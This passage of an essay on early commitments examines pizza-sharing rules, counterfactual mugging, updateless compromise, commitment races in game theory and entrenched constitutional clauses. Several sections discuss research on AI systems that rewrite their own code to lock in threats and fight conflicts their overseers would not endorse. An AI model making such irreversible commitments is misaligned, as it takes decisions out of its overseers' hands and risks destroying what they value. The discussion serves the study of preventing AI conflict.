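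The brothers may not need a rule if they can pay each other. If they start with half each, the hungrier one could buy two slices at the table for 2 each. He would end up with 14 instead of 12, and his brother with 6 instead of 4. Each could still expect 10 beforehand, and neither would want to back out. This works if money is worth the same to both and the hungrier brother has some. An early agreement therefore adds most when the party with the greater need will have nothing to offer in return.

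The rule also requires some way to tell who is hungrier. Both brothers have a reason to claim to be, and one could skip lunch to win the larger share. Ord sees a similar danger in ordinary moral trade, where someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Hunger is hard to fake for long, but a sincere change of moral view may be much harder to verify, especially if claiming one brings more resources.

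By this standard, the treaty between Aston and Barrow gave neither town insurance against a change in its own values. The terms did not depend on what either town later valued, so Barrow received nothing extra when its people lost interest in the forest and wanted more grazing land. A treaty that provided such insurance might have promised more of the island to whichever town later had more use for it.

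### Paying after the coin has landed

The less hungry brother has to decide whether to honour a bargain from which he can now only lose. Decision theorists study a starker version of this choice. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You have to decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

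Paying now brings nothing in return. But before the toss, a person who would pay could expect

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a person who would refuse could expect nothing. Anyone who heard about the game in advance would want to precommit, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused. Nesov rules this out by having you learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

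An updateless agent pays anyway, because that is the policy it would have chosen before the toss. It still responds to what it learns. Oesterheld gives the example of biting into an apple that tastes foul. The best policy before the bite is to throw the apple away if it tastes foul and eat it if it tastes good, so an updateless agent does what anyone else would. Updateless agents and ordinary agents act differently only when someone's treatment of them in one situation depends on what they would do in another.

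Many people feel that paying is absurd, because the person handing over the $100 knows that the $10,000 will never come. Refusing looks worse in a variant where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who pay in both cases always end up $9,900 ahead, and people who never pay get nothing. The variant shows that it can be profitable to care about what one would have done. It doesn't settle whether the loser in the original game should pay, because that person gets nothing back.

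Another reply is that a different being might reward people for refusing to pay. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* describes one, No-mega, that would give $10,000 to anyone who would not have paid Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying is the better policy when 4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p, that is, when p is below about one third. So the right policy depends on which beings one expects to meet. This is a fair point about how to choose a policy, but it gives no reason to abandon a good one after losing the coin toss.

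In an updateless compromise, the parties apply this reasoning to a bargain, weighing each other's interests as they would have before learning whose were easier to serve. Oesterheld illustrates it with two agents who want cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow each may press one of two buttons for a machine that makes only one flavour, but they don't yet know which flavour. The first button sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other agent. They cannot talk, but they think alike, so each can expect the other to settle on the same policy.

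Suppose the button for oneself sends one unit of cake. A unit is worth 2 to the agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other agent. On the second day, the machine turns out to make vanilla.

| Policy | What each expects on day one | Strawberry lover on day two | Vanilla lover on day two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to itself | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
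| Both send cake to whoever prefers the flavour | 2.2 | 0 | 4.4 |

On the first day, both agents should choose the third policy, the compromise. On the second day, the strawberry lover would rather switch to either of the others. Oesterheld concludes that the agents should commit to the compromise before they learn the flavour, and more generally that they should become updateless before they receive such news, though this advice also gives agents a reason to hurry.

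In the cake example, unlike in Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the uncertainty is about an agent's own values, so the self that gives something up may not care about what the other possible self would have gained. In Nesov's game, the person who pays on tails and the person who would have won on heads both want money. But if Barrow stopped caring about forests, it would be asked to give up pasture because the agreement would have saved more trees if it had kept caring. That gives Barrow a reason to comply only if it still accepts the outlook it had when it signed.

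### Choosing rules for a society

Political philosophers have long made a similar argument. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argue that self-interested people could agree on a constitution because its rules last a long time and nobody can be sure of their future position. People therefore have reason to choose rules that would serve them reasonably well in any position.

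Suppose a country has ten industries, and the most influential one will win a tariff. The tariff brings that industry 10 and costs every industry 2, including the one it protects. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, each has an expected gain of 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so all ten would sign a ban on tariffs. If the steel industry then learns that it has the most influence, it can expect to gain 8 from a tariff and will want the ban lifted. Any industry that put its chance of winning the tariff above 20% before signing would refuse to sign.

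This makes the agreement fragile, because people learn about their position all the time. In *Rationality, uncertainty, and unanimity*, Schaefer (2021) formally models such agreements between parties who maximise expected utility, must agree unanimously, and are unsure how society works. Schaefer argues that requiring the parties to update their beliefs rationally as evidence comes in leads to a decisive objection to justifying rules by such agreements.

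A newer version of the contract argument tries to avoid the problem by changing what people are unsure about. Even a woman who knows that she is rich and well connected may not know what she will care about after she has children or changes her religion, so she has a reason to support rules that keep open options she doesn't want now. The argument builds on Kreps's account of menus. Suppose two friends must book a restaurant for next month, when one now prefers meat and the other fish. Each thinks there is a 30% chance that her taste will change, and being stuck with the wrong menu would be as bad for her as losing $10. Each should then accept a restaurant that serves both if it costs her less than 0.3 × $10 = $3 extra. If both were certain of their tastes, they would not have this reason to agree.

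This kind of uncertainty doesn't vanish when people find out where they stand in society, though it tends to shrink as they get older. Somebody who is certain of their values gains nothing from the flexible rule and can hold out for better terms. Agreement is also often harder than in the restaurant example, where each friend can order her own dish. A street cannot both keep its old houses and replace them with flats. Residents who disagree about building might still accept permits that expire and come up for review, because each side would lose less if it was outvoted or changed its mind. But when a permit expires, the residents must settle the conflict again.

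The brothers' rule raises what each can expect by fixing in advance who gives way to whom. The flexible rule leaves the division open and protects people from being trapped. It relies less on the loser's loyalty, but it does little for someone whose new values require more resources than they own.

### Adding up different values

The pizza example assumes that the brothers' numbers share a scale. Oesterheld points out that the usual way of representing preferences doesn't provide one. If a set of numbers describes how an agent chooses between gambles, the same numbers multiplied by 100 describe it equally well. If the less hungry brother valued each slice at 5 instead of 1, he would make all the same choices about pizza, but maximizing the sum would now mean giving him most of it.

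The parties could look for a common measure of hunger in how long ago each last ate, but moral views have no measure that simple. Ord doubts there is any sensible way to total the gains from moral trade across different views, and notes that many moral theories reject measuring such gains at all. Ordinary moral trade does not need a total, because Victoria and Paul each need only check that the deal is better on their own view. But an insurance agreement may make things worse on the view a party ends up with.

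The best reply is that the signers don't need a total either. Before dinner, each brother compares "six slices if I'm hungrier and two if I'm not" with "four either way". Both are prospects for himself, so he can prefer the first without comparing his hunger with his brother's. If he is unsure of his future values, the comparison is harder but still possible. He might think that more would be at stake if he came to care about wild animals than if he came to care about opera, and sign on that basis. His current preferences would then justify the agreement, but the opera lover he may become could reject the exchange rate, and no neutral measure would show that he was wrong.

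Parties who want one set of weights for everybody can also consider who gains when choosing them. One common method sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Oesterheld objects that this can leave someone worse off than having no agreement. For example, an agent who cares almost entirely about one rare outcome would nearly always be overruled by an agent who only sorts outcomes into good and bad. He suggests looking for weights that give every party the same expected gain. If suitable weights exist, parties who get the scale wrong can still all expect to gain, though some will gain more than others. But Oesterheld finds that no weights reliably benefit every agent when everyone already knows how much of each flavour of cake each agent owns.

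### Where to start from

These calculations depend on how much the parties know when they agree. A week before dinner, each brother may be equally likely to be the hungrier. By noon on the day, one has missed breakfast and is now more likely to be the hungrier. Philosophers sometimes avoid this difficulty by imagining an original position, in which people choose principles without knowing who they are. But actual people always know something about themselves, and CLR's post argues that updateless compromise seems to have no true original position. An agent could go back to the day it first understood the case for updatelessness, or to what it should have believed before working out even the facts of logic, though Gloor admits to not understanding the second idea.

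People who actually sign an agreement don't need to be completely ignorant of their risks, just as a homeowner can insure her house even though she knows the wiring is old. The parties only need to find a date when both still face a risk and both expect to gain, and signing then fixes the starting point.

This reply doesn't help when nobody made an agreement. If the brothers never discussed the pizza, the less hungry one can say that he isn't bound by a rule he would have accepted last week. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same objection to social contract theories, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A committed updateless agent would give up the slices anyway, but it would have to explain why last week is the right time to judge from, rather than noon today.

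Gloor suggests a middle course, in which people resolve now to honour any commitment they later conclude it would have been rational to make earlier. They would at least make this resolution at a definite time. But they would have to accept losses they cannot yet estimate, and Gloor doubts that they could follow through after learning that they had lost.

### Parties who already suspect

Even people who have thought little about their values may have some idea which side of an agreement they will end up on. CLR's post treats this as a serious problem for cooperation between agents who cannot communicate and rely on making the same decision. If one agent commits because it has a good feeling about its chances, it cannot expect an agent without that feeling to do the same.

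In the pizza case, a brother's suspicion about who will be hungrier has to be fairly strong before it prevents agreement. Let p be his chance of being the hungrier one. An equal split is worth 12p + 4(1 − p) to him, and the six-and-two rule is worth 18p + 2(1 − p), so he should prefer the rule whenever p is above 25%. If the brothers agree about the odds, both will sign as long as each has at least a 25% chance of being hungrier.

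Beyond that point they can change the terms. Suppose both think the younger brother has only a 20% chance of being the hungrier one. They could start with equal shares and agree that he will give up one slice if he is less hungry but receive two if he is hungrier. His expected gain is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, and his brother's is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2. Agents who cannot communicate cannot negotiate terms this way, though Oesterheld doubts that any of them knows enough about the wider universe to have more than a weak suspicion about such odds.

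Private suspicions do more damage. In Hirshleifer's example of a market, everyone owns the same goods and faces the same risks. A person who secretly learns what will happen can expect utility of 10.21 instead of 9.54, but if everyone learns it, expected utility stays at 9.54. The informed person's gain comes entirely from the others. Someone who reflects in private before bargaining may have a similar advantage, which gives the other side reason to worry.

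Suppose the older brother privately knows whether his chance of being hungrier is 90% or 10%, and the younger thinks the two are equally likely. The older brother will sign the six-and-two rule only if his chance is 90%. If he is willing to sign, the younger brother can infer that his own chance is just 10%, so he refuses, even though he began by thinking the odds were even. If the older brother revealed what he knew, they could still find terms that suited both, but he would do better by claiming to expect little appetite and asking for generous terms in return. They could avoid the problem by signing before either knew anything the other didn't, which gives both a reason to settle early.

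## Why might agents rush to commit when all would do better to wait?

The two brothers could gain by settling early because they would settle together. A party can also fix its own terms alone and leave the other side to accept them or fight. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, shows the appeal of doing so. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves scores 1, and the one who swerves scores −1. If both swerve, each scores 0, and if they crash, each scores −10. One driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The other sees this and swerves, because he can now choose only between −1 and −10.

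If she throws out her steering wheel and he has already thrown out his, they crash. Whether she should take that risk depends on p, the chance she gives that his wheel is already gone. Suppose that two drivers who keep their wheels will both swerve. If she throws hers out, her expected payoff is (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p. If she keeps it, she will swerve, and her expected payoff is −p. Throwing it out is therefore better whenever p is below 10%. Two drivers who each put the chance at 5% will both throw out their wheels and crash.

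In a game of chicken, being able to commit can leave both drivers worse off even when their estimates are accurate. If each driver throws out the steering wheel 10% of the time, neither can gain by doing it more or less often, yet each has an expected payoff of −0.1. If the wheels couldn't be removed, each could expect 0.

### The argument for committing first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that the same pressure acts on any agent that chooses entirely by the consequences it expects. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about. If a robber makes it choose between paying and dying, it pays, as it would if bad weather had forced the same choice. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others set up, and bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating.

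Concern for reputation usually discourages giving in to threats. A child who hands over her lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow, so she may refuse even if she cares only about consequences. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little, yielding can still be the better choice. Repeated dealings don't always help either. According to the folk theorem in game theory, patient players who keep meeting can sustain almost any division that gives each more than they could secure alone, provided each expects punishment for departing from it. If one player is first to make a credible threat to punish anything except a 90–10 split, the other may do best to accept 10.

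An agent of this kind yields to a commitment it learns of whenever fighting would leave it worse off. Its opponent can therefore take most of whatever they are dividing by committing first and letting it find out. So each agent wants to commit before learning what the other has done, because if it learns that the other has already committed, it will yield. Each can also see that the other has the same incentive, which is a reason to commit even earlier. They end up committing before they have learned much about each other or thought much about what to ask for.

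Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or pass. Suppose a pot starts at 5 and doubles with each pass, and whoever ends the game takes four-fifths of it. The first player can take 4. If she passes, the second player can take 8 and leave her 2, so she takes the 4. If both had passed until the fourth turn, the pot would have reached 40, and even the smaller share would have been 8. In a commitment race, the agents' knowledge grows as they wait, as the pot does here.

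Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh the advantage of moving first against the value of thinking longer. He claims only that the race to move first makes them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He concedes that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. But people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its own code, and others might find its commitments easier to believe.

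### What "first" means

The winner of a commitment race need not be the one who commits first in time. Suppose Ana signs an irrevocable demand on Monday, and Ben signs his on Wednesday without having heard of hers. Ana's two-day lead gains her nothing. Suppose instead that Ben, a good judge of character, works out on Monday that Ana will sign an extreme demand on Friday and stick to it, so he settles for less on Tuesday. Ana wins even though Ben moved three days before her, because only Ben's choice depended on what the other would do.

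Kokotajlo describes this as each agent learning on its own timeline and, at any point, giving way to the commitments it has learned of so far. Ben lost because he understood Ana too well. If he had understood less, he would have held out for more, and if Ana had expected that, she would have had a reason to ask for less.

An agent can lose the race to commit just by thinking, because a good guess that the other side will commit has the same effect as seeing it happen. The agent may need only some elementary game theory to guess that the other side will be stubborn. An agent that fears losing this way may stop thinking and commit based on whatever vague impression it has.

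A driver might try to defend herself by putting on a blindfold, but that is also a commitment. If she can't see whether the other driver still has a steering wheel, he can't influence her by throwing it away, and if both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw away the wheel. But she has also bound herself to act on what she already believes. If he sees her put the blindfold on and thinks she expects him to swerve, his best response is to swerve.

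### Two fair rules that clash

Agents can end up fighting even if none of them is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and then each rewrites itself to punish bullies heavily. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

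Both are respectable rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. John Nash proposed in 1950 choosing the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains in utility, compared with having no agreement. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party should gain the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain, and that this fraction should be as large as possible.

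Suppose A and B must divide one unit of a resource, and both get nothing if they disagree. A's utility is its share, x, and B's is the square root of its share, √(1 − x). Nash's rule maximises the product of their utilities, x√(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of the highest utility it could get. That maximum is 1 for both, so x = √(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.618.

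| Rule | A's share | B's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

If A commits to its share under Nash's rule and B commits to its share under the other rule, they demand 0.667 + 0.382 = 1.049 of a resource of size 1. Each thinks the other is asking for 0.049 too much. If both have bound themselves to fight unfair demands, they lose the whole resource in a dispute over about a twentieth of it. If each had used the other's rule, they would have demanded only 0.951, but each has a reason to favour the rule that gives it more.

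One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. For example, A and B could each resolve to accept 0.025 less than their rule prescribes, and their demands would then just be compatible. Kokotajlo replies that the race may make agents commit before they are wise enough to think of this. They would first need to realise that others might use a different rule, which they are more likely to do if they wait.

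Adding exceptions to a commitment has the same limitation, because an agent can only add exceptions it has thought of. While looking for them, it may also notice that some rival will be stubborn whatever the agent does, and making an exception for that rival would mean giving in.

### The values behind the demands

So far, A and B have known what they want. If they are still working out their values, a party that commits to a demand early also locks in the preferences behind it. A's claim to 0.667 depends on B's utility being √(1 − x). If B reflects and comes to value every part of the resource equally, its utility becomes 1 − x, and both rules give each party half. If A has already committed to the number 0.667, it must fight for a share that it would now consider bullying to demand.

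A could have committed to applying Nash's rule to whatever the parties value when they meet. That would let the parties reflect first but, like the brothers' pizza rule, it would encourage false claims about their values. Even if B reflects sincerely, B may drift towards the conclusion that gets it a better deal.

A's own values may change too. For example, a community might pledge to fight for two-thirds of a valley because it wants to farm there, and later decide that the valley should stay wild. If the pledge covers only the amount of land, the community can at least leave its share wild, but it is still committed to its old judgement about how much land was worth a war.

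Being open to persuasion can also weaken a bargaining position. If a rival expects the community to grow less attached to the valley, the rival can hold out for more of it. The community could strengthen its position by making its attachment permanent, say through a constitution that nobody can amend, but it would then give up some of its freedom to reflect.

Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If she could have bound herself to the threat, she would have risked her life for something she wanted at age two. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he couldn't truly commit to it.

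The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), co-written by Jesse Clifton, calls this danger unendorsed conflict. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) The paper defines it as conflict between AI systems that results from decisions none of the people they act for would endorse after appropriate reflection. It acknowledges that this definition is vague, for reasons like those Carlsmith gives. Some cases are still clear, since on few accounts of reflection would people endorse destroying a resource in a dispute over a twentieth of it.

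### Is there any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that capable agents, such as an artificial superintelligence (ASI), face no real time pressure. The post considers agents in distant parts of the universe that learn about each other only by running simulations. Such an agent must commit before it simulates the others and sees their commitments, and before its own thinking becomes too elaborate for them to simulate. Until then, it can think for as long as it likes about what to ask for.

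The post also proposes a way to keep small misjudgements from becoming disasters. Each side chooses a target share and destroys anything the other takes beyond the remainder. It then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which it falls short of its own target. If both aim for 51% of a pie, each ends up with 47%. The second penalty is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, a side could demand 70% at no risk, because it would get 70% from a timid opponent and do no worse against a firm one than if it had asked for less.

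Under this scheme, each party in the clash between the two fairness rules would lose twice the overlap of 0.049. A would keep about 0.57 and B about 0.28, so they would waste 15% of the resource instead of all of it. But large misjudgements could still waste the whole resource, as they would if each side demanded two-thirds.

A note added to the post a few days later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the claim that there is no hurry. Suppose an agent that commits before looking makes an exception: it will yield to any rival that has made itself unable to yield, as long as the rival did so without knowing about the exception. This spares the agent some pointless fights. It also gives rivals no incentive to make themselves unable to yield, because it doesn't apply to those who knew about it. A sensible agent might well add the exception. But if sensible agents do, a rival that makes itself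 unable to yield early, before learning of the exception, wins after all.

The argument also requires an agent to plan for its rivals without imagining them accurately enough to learn what they will demand. Agents who live near each other have more deadlines than these two, because a neighbour may arm itself or seize the land while they think. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* notes that AI systems might be much better than people at making believable promises, for instance by letting others inspect copies of themselves, but it still lists strategic pressures early in the development of AGI among the reasons they might fight.

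### Refusing to yield

Another reply is that sensible agents don't give in to whoever commits first. Suppose two people must divide $10, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. The second person can accept with a probability of slightly less than 5/6. The first can then expect slightly less than $5, so demanding more than $5 gains nothing, however early the demand is made. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls this approach the Fair Policy and names the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as a defender. In the clash of fairness rules, if B could hear A's demand of 0.667 before answering, B would accept it with a probability of about 0.618/0.667, or 93%, and they would fight only 7% of the time.

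DiGiovanni objects that the policy solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other party takes it into account when choosing a demand. A person who follows the Fair Policy refuses to let the other side's commitment determine her own, and the other side may do the same for the same reason. Suppose someone has irrevocably demanded $9 because he thinks most people give in. Someone following the Fair Policy will refuse him about four times in nine, and then both get nothing. His demand may have been a good bet when he made it, even if it looks foolish afterward.

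Demanding $9 can be a good bet even when few people are timid. If 10% of people always give in and the rest follow the Fair Policy, a person who demands $9 can expect about 0.1 × $9 + 0.9 × $5 = $5.40, which is more than the fair share. The others could deter him by refusing more often, but that would lead to more fights.

Yudkowsky has also suggested that when demands clash, each side should make a series of offers that are worse for itself and very slightly worse for the other. The two sides would eventually reach a deal that wastes something but avoids a fight. DiGiovanni thinks a party confident of winning might refuse to take part, for fear that the other side would ask for more once it was protected from the worst outcome.

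Parfit examines a purer form of refusal in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people share a desert island. One has enslaved the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and he always carries out his threats. She can free herself by visibly becoming someone who ignores all threats, because he would then gain nothing by making them. But after she does this, he forgets that she has changed and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She refuses, and they die. Parfit thinks it was rational for her to become someone who would refuse, but that the refusal itself was irrational.

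Being willing to refuse a demand can still protect people who never have to do so, because it can deter others from committing. In the game of Chicken above, a driver who visibly commits gains 1 if the other yields and loses 10 if the other doesn't, so committing loses on average once more than one driver in eleven refuses to yield. Anger, pride and law all make people less willing to give in to bullies, and agents that learn from human history may pick up similar habits. DiGiovanni expects extreme demands to be unusual, because more kinds of agent will accept a fair one. But he thinks some agents with very different values may find conflict worth risking.

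### Deciding as an earlier self would have

Updateless agents seem able to avoid the race, because they may not need to bind themselves in advance. Such an agent could wait and learn, then do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. DiGiovanni grants that this would prevent some foolish commitments, if agents can do it and others believe they will. For example, an agent that had never considered the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule could take it into account after meeting someone who uses it.

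But two updateless agents can still crash. To keep its bargaining power, each must choose regardless of what the other demands. They are then playing Chicken simultaneously, and they may have started with different beliefs. With the scores used above, each will go straight if its early beliefs gave the other less than a 10% chance of doing so. Kokotajlo thinks the race also gives agents a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible, which he says is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once". *Open-minded updatelessness* adds that early AI systems might become updateless before they have conceived of some relevant possibilities.

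Defenders of updatelessness correctly reply that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn any fact and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. But the earlier self must still decide which facts the action should depend on. A driver who always responds to what the other driver does will never crash, but he can force her to give way. Ignoring what he does prevents this, but then she will sometimes crash. She can't put off this choice until she has learned everything, because her decision would then depend on what she had learned. She has to choose based on her early beliefs, and an agent with different early beliefs may choose differently.

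Greater intelligence may not stop agents from rushing to commit. A stronger Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Bargaining with equally able rivals is partly similar, because as agents become better at finding agreements, they also become better at finding ways to get a little more for themselves. The ability to find agreements may grow faster, but this would need a separate argument.

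Competition might weed out the agents most likely to crash, much as gamblers who keep staking everything eventually go broke. But it might also weed out agents that always yield, because others would take their resources. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

### Leaving it to wiser successors

Leaving the bargaining to later agents who know more might reduce the danger of committing in ignorance, but DiGiovanni thinks less of the work can wait than one reader of his post suggests. The reader proposes leaving most of these problems to future AI systems, which should be good at decision theory and able to see the strategic situation for themselves. DiGiovanni replies that commitment races are subtle, and that an AI system that is good at other problems may have had no practice with them. He adds that people might build bad bargaining policies into early systems before any wiser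 ones exist. He also doubts that there is a single correct decision theory that all capable agents would eventually reach.

The Center on Long-Term Risk sequence that Clifton co-wrote similarly argues that AI systems that sincerely try to do what their overseers want could still fight wars the overseers would reject on reflection. Their designers might have locked in an architecture that can't solve commitment problems, or a catastrophe might have left the overseers unable to correct a misunderstanding. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that people can't safely leave the prevention of conflict to AI systems, and that developers are better placed to coordinate than more far-sighted successors would be.

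One possible reason to commit early is that a wiser successor will know more about what its rivals have committed to and, if it responds only to consequences, will have more commitments to yield to. Developers may find it easier to agree on limits before they know whose systems will be stronger or what those systems will demand. They could also adopt safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone better off whatever they demand.

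None of this shows that disaster is likely. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. They argue for working on the problem now because the stakes are high and some early commitments may be impossible to undo.

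## Do early commitments last once the parties have changed their minds?

Barrow's livestock ban lasted a century because a bank held the town's money and Aston could veto any change. Whether other commitments survive a change of mind depends on what makes them hard to break or change and on who still gains from them.

### What holds a commitment in place

The simplest way to make an early commitment last is to change something physically, such as by felling an old forest. But many changes that look irreversible are only expensive to reverse. Between 2011 and 2014, engineers removed two dams from the Elwha River in Washington State, about a century after the first was finished, and salmon began to return. Even when a physical change is permanent, people remain largely free to change how they use what is left. A town that can't restore the forest it cleared for a racecourse can still close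 the racecourse.

An outside enforcer can hold people to promises they could otherwise break easily, but the enforcer has to interpret the promise. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend. According to *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell 2025), Waldron worries that this arrangement depends on the friend's judgement, which the drinker doesn't control. If the drinker's child falls ill during the party and nobody else is fit to drive, the friend must decide whether to return the keys. Rothwell replies that the purpose of handing over the keys is to give up control. Still, a friend who would return them for a good reason might also return them for a bad one. Inflation can also weaken penalties. At 3% a year, a fine fixed in money loses about 95% of its value over a century.

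States have a further problem, because usually no higher authority can enforce their promises. Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, compares this to the puzzle of whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. A ruler who can change any law cannot make a promise that is safe from repeal. In the seventeenth century, English kings repudiated debts and once seized bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London, so lenders charged them more than they charged rich subjects. Law draws on Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who argue that the settlement after the revolution of 1688 solved this problem by giving Parliament control of taxation and making judges harder to dismiss. The Crown could then borrow far more at lower rates.

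Law adds that the settlement only moved the problem to Parliament, which now had the unlimited power and could not bind itself. In 2005, Law had little doubt that British courts would accept a statute withdrawing the country from the European Union. Britain left in 2020, after 47 years of membership.

The earlier kings had broken their promises even though they risked losing their lenders, and a simple calculation shows why reputation can fail. Suppose a king would gain 100 by defaulting, while a good reputation would save him 10 a year on loans. At 5% interest, those savings are worth 200 today, so he should pay his debts. If he also has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing his throne, they are worth only 60, and he should default. Reputation therefore protects lenders least when a regime is in danger, which is also when the regime is likely to need money.

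Reputation also depends on what onlookers admire. If their values have changed too, a party may improve its reputation by breaking an old promise. Few people today would think worse of a state for abandoning a treaty that required it to return runaway slaves.

Founders can instead entrust a commitment to successors they choose or train to keep it, such as trustees, monks or constitutional judges. These people may care about the commitment for its own sake. But they have to apply it to cases the founders never imagined, and they choose and train their own successors, so small differences can build up. Successors independent enough to resist the founders' second thoughts can also pursue aims of their own.

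Finally, a commitment can last because the later self feels obliged to keep it. Barrow might keep its word because it thinks promises should be kept, or because it accepts the case for updatelessness. This works even when nobody is watching, but reflection can weaken a belief in promises as easily as a love of forests. It is also a lot to ask of people who never promised anything, such as those bound by the island treaty a century after its signing, when everyone who had voted for it was dead.

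### Buying a way out

None of these supports matters much if all the parties want to end the agreement. If Aston also stopped caring about livestock, the towns could quickly cancel the ban and ask the bank for their money. But a clause that still benefits one party will normally last until somebody pays that party to give it up.

Suppose lifting the ban is worth 8 million to Barrow, and Aston would accept livestock on the island for any payment above 5 million. If Barrow pays 6 million, it gains 2 million and Aston gains 1 million. But if Barrow has only 2 million, the ban stays, even though Barrow would gain more from lifting it than Aston would lose. Barrow might borrow the rest against its future income from grazing. Borrowing would be harder if Barrow wanted the ban lifted for moral reasons, because the moral benefit would bring in no income to repay the loan.

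Barrow could also release Aston from its promise about the forest, which no longer matters to Barrow. If Aston values the right to sell the timber at 4 million, Barrow can offer that right plus its 2 million in cash. Aston would accept, and the island would end up with cattle and no forest, the outcome both towns signed the treaty to avoid. If fire had already destroyed the forest, Barrow could have offered only its cash, and the ban would have stood.

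A party may refuse to give up a moral clause at any price. People who think it wrong to raise animals for food may think it equally wrong to sell someone else permission to do so. Even if Aston is willing to sell, it has a reason to exaggerate how much it values the clause so that Barrow will offer more.

Each additional party with a veto makes a buy-out harder. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first national charter of the United States, any change needed approval from Congress and every state legislature. GPO's *Article V* (2022), part of the US government's official commentary on the Constitution, cites a complaint by Charles Pinckney of South Carolina that measures had failed after eleven or twelve of the thirteen states agreed to them. Under such a rule, even a state that hardly minds a change can demand most of the gain in return for its vote.

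A veto is worth much less when the other parties can leave and start again. The other states eventually did this instead of offering the holdouts something in return for their consent. The Articles declared the Union perpetual, but once nine states had ratified the new Constitution, it took effect among the states that ratified it. Rhode Island stayed out until 1790 and joined while Congress was considering a ban on trade with it.

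### Clauses that nobody may amend

The new Constitution was easier to change. Under Article V, two-thirds of each house of Congress usually propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states must then approve it. The drafters exempted two subjects from this procedure.

At the Constitutional Convention, John Rutledge of South Carolina refused to let states "not interested in that property and prejudiced against it" change the articles on slavery, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment*. The delegates immediately agreed to forbid, until 1808, any amendment to the clause that stopped Congress from banning slave imports. They gave the same protection to a clause limiting certain taxes on land and slaves.

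The protection lasted for its full term. In 1807 Congress banned slave imports, effective 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. South Carolina had reopened its ports to the trade in 1803, and traders brought in tens of thousands of people before the ban took effect. The enslaved had no part in the bargain and no means of buying it out.

The case shows that a commitment can hold to its last day, but the bar on amendments may have contributed little. The southern states could have blocked an amendment anyway, since ratification required three-quarters of the states. The end date may have mattered more, because opponents of the trade knew when an ordinary majority in Congress would be enough to ban it.

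In 1861, Congress tried to protect slavery permanently. It approved a proposed Thirteenth Amendment, introduced in the House by Thomas Corwin of Ohio, that would have prohibited any later amendment letting Congress interfere with slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the Civil War prevented its adoption. In 1865, the states instead adopted a Thirteenth Amendment that abolished slavery.

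The other protected subject was equal representation in the Senate, which no state can lose without its own consent. Roger Sherman of Connecticut feared that three-quarters of the states might combine against the rest. According to James Madison's notes, "the circulating murmurs of the small States" prompted the clause, and the delegates accepted it without debate. The clause has no end date, and each state still has two senators. In 1790 Virginia had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware, and California now has nearly seventy times as many as Wyoming.

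Under the Constitution, no state can lose its equal representation in the Senate without its consent. Some scholars think this rule could be avoided in two steps, by first repealing it and then changing the Senate. Others argue that past generations cannot limit the will of the people today. GPO's commentary rejects both arguments, because either route would still deprive a state of equal representation without its consent. Equal representation is the clearest constitutional example of a bargain that lasts because some of its parties, in this case the small states, still benefit from it. It is hard to imagine what the large states could offer them to give it up.

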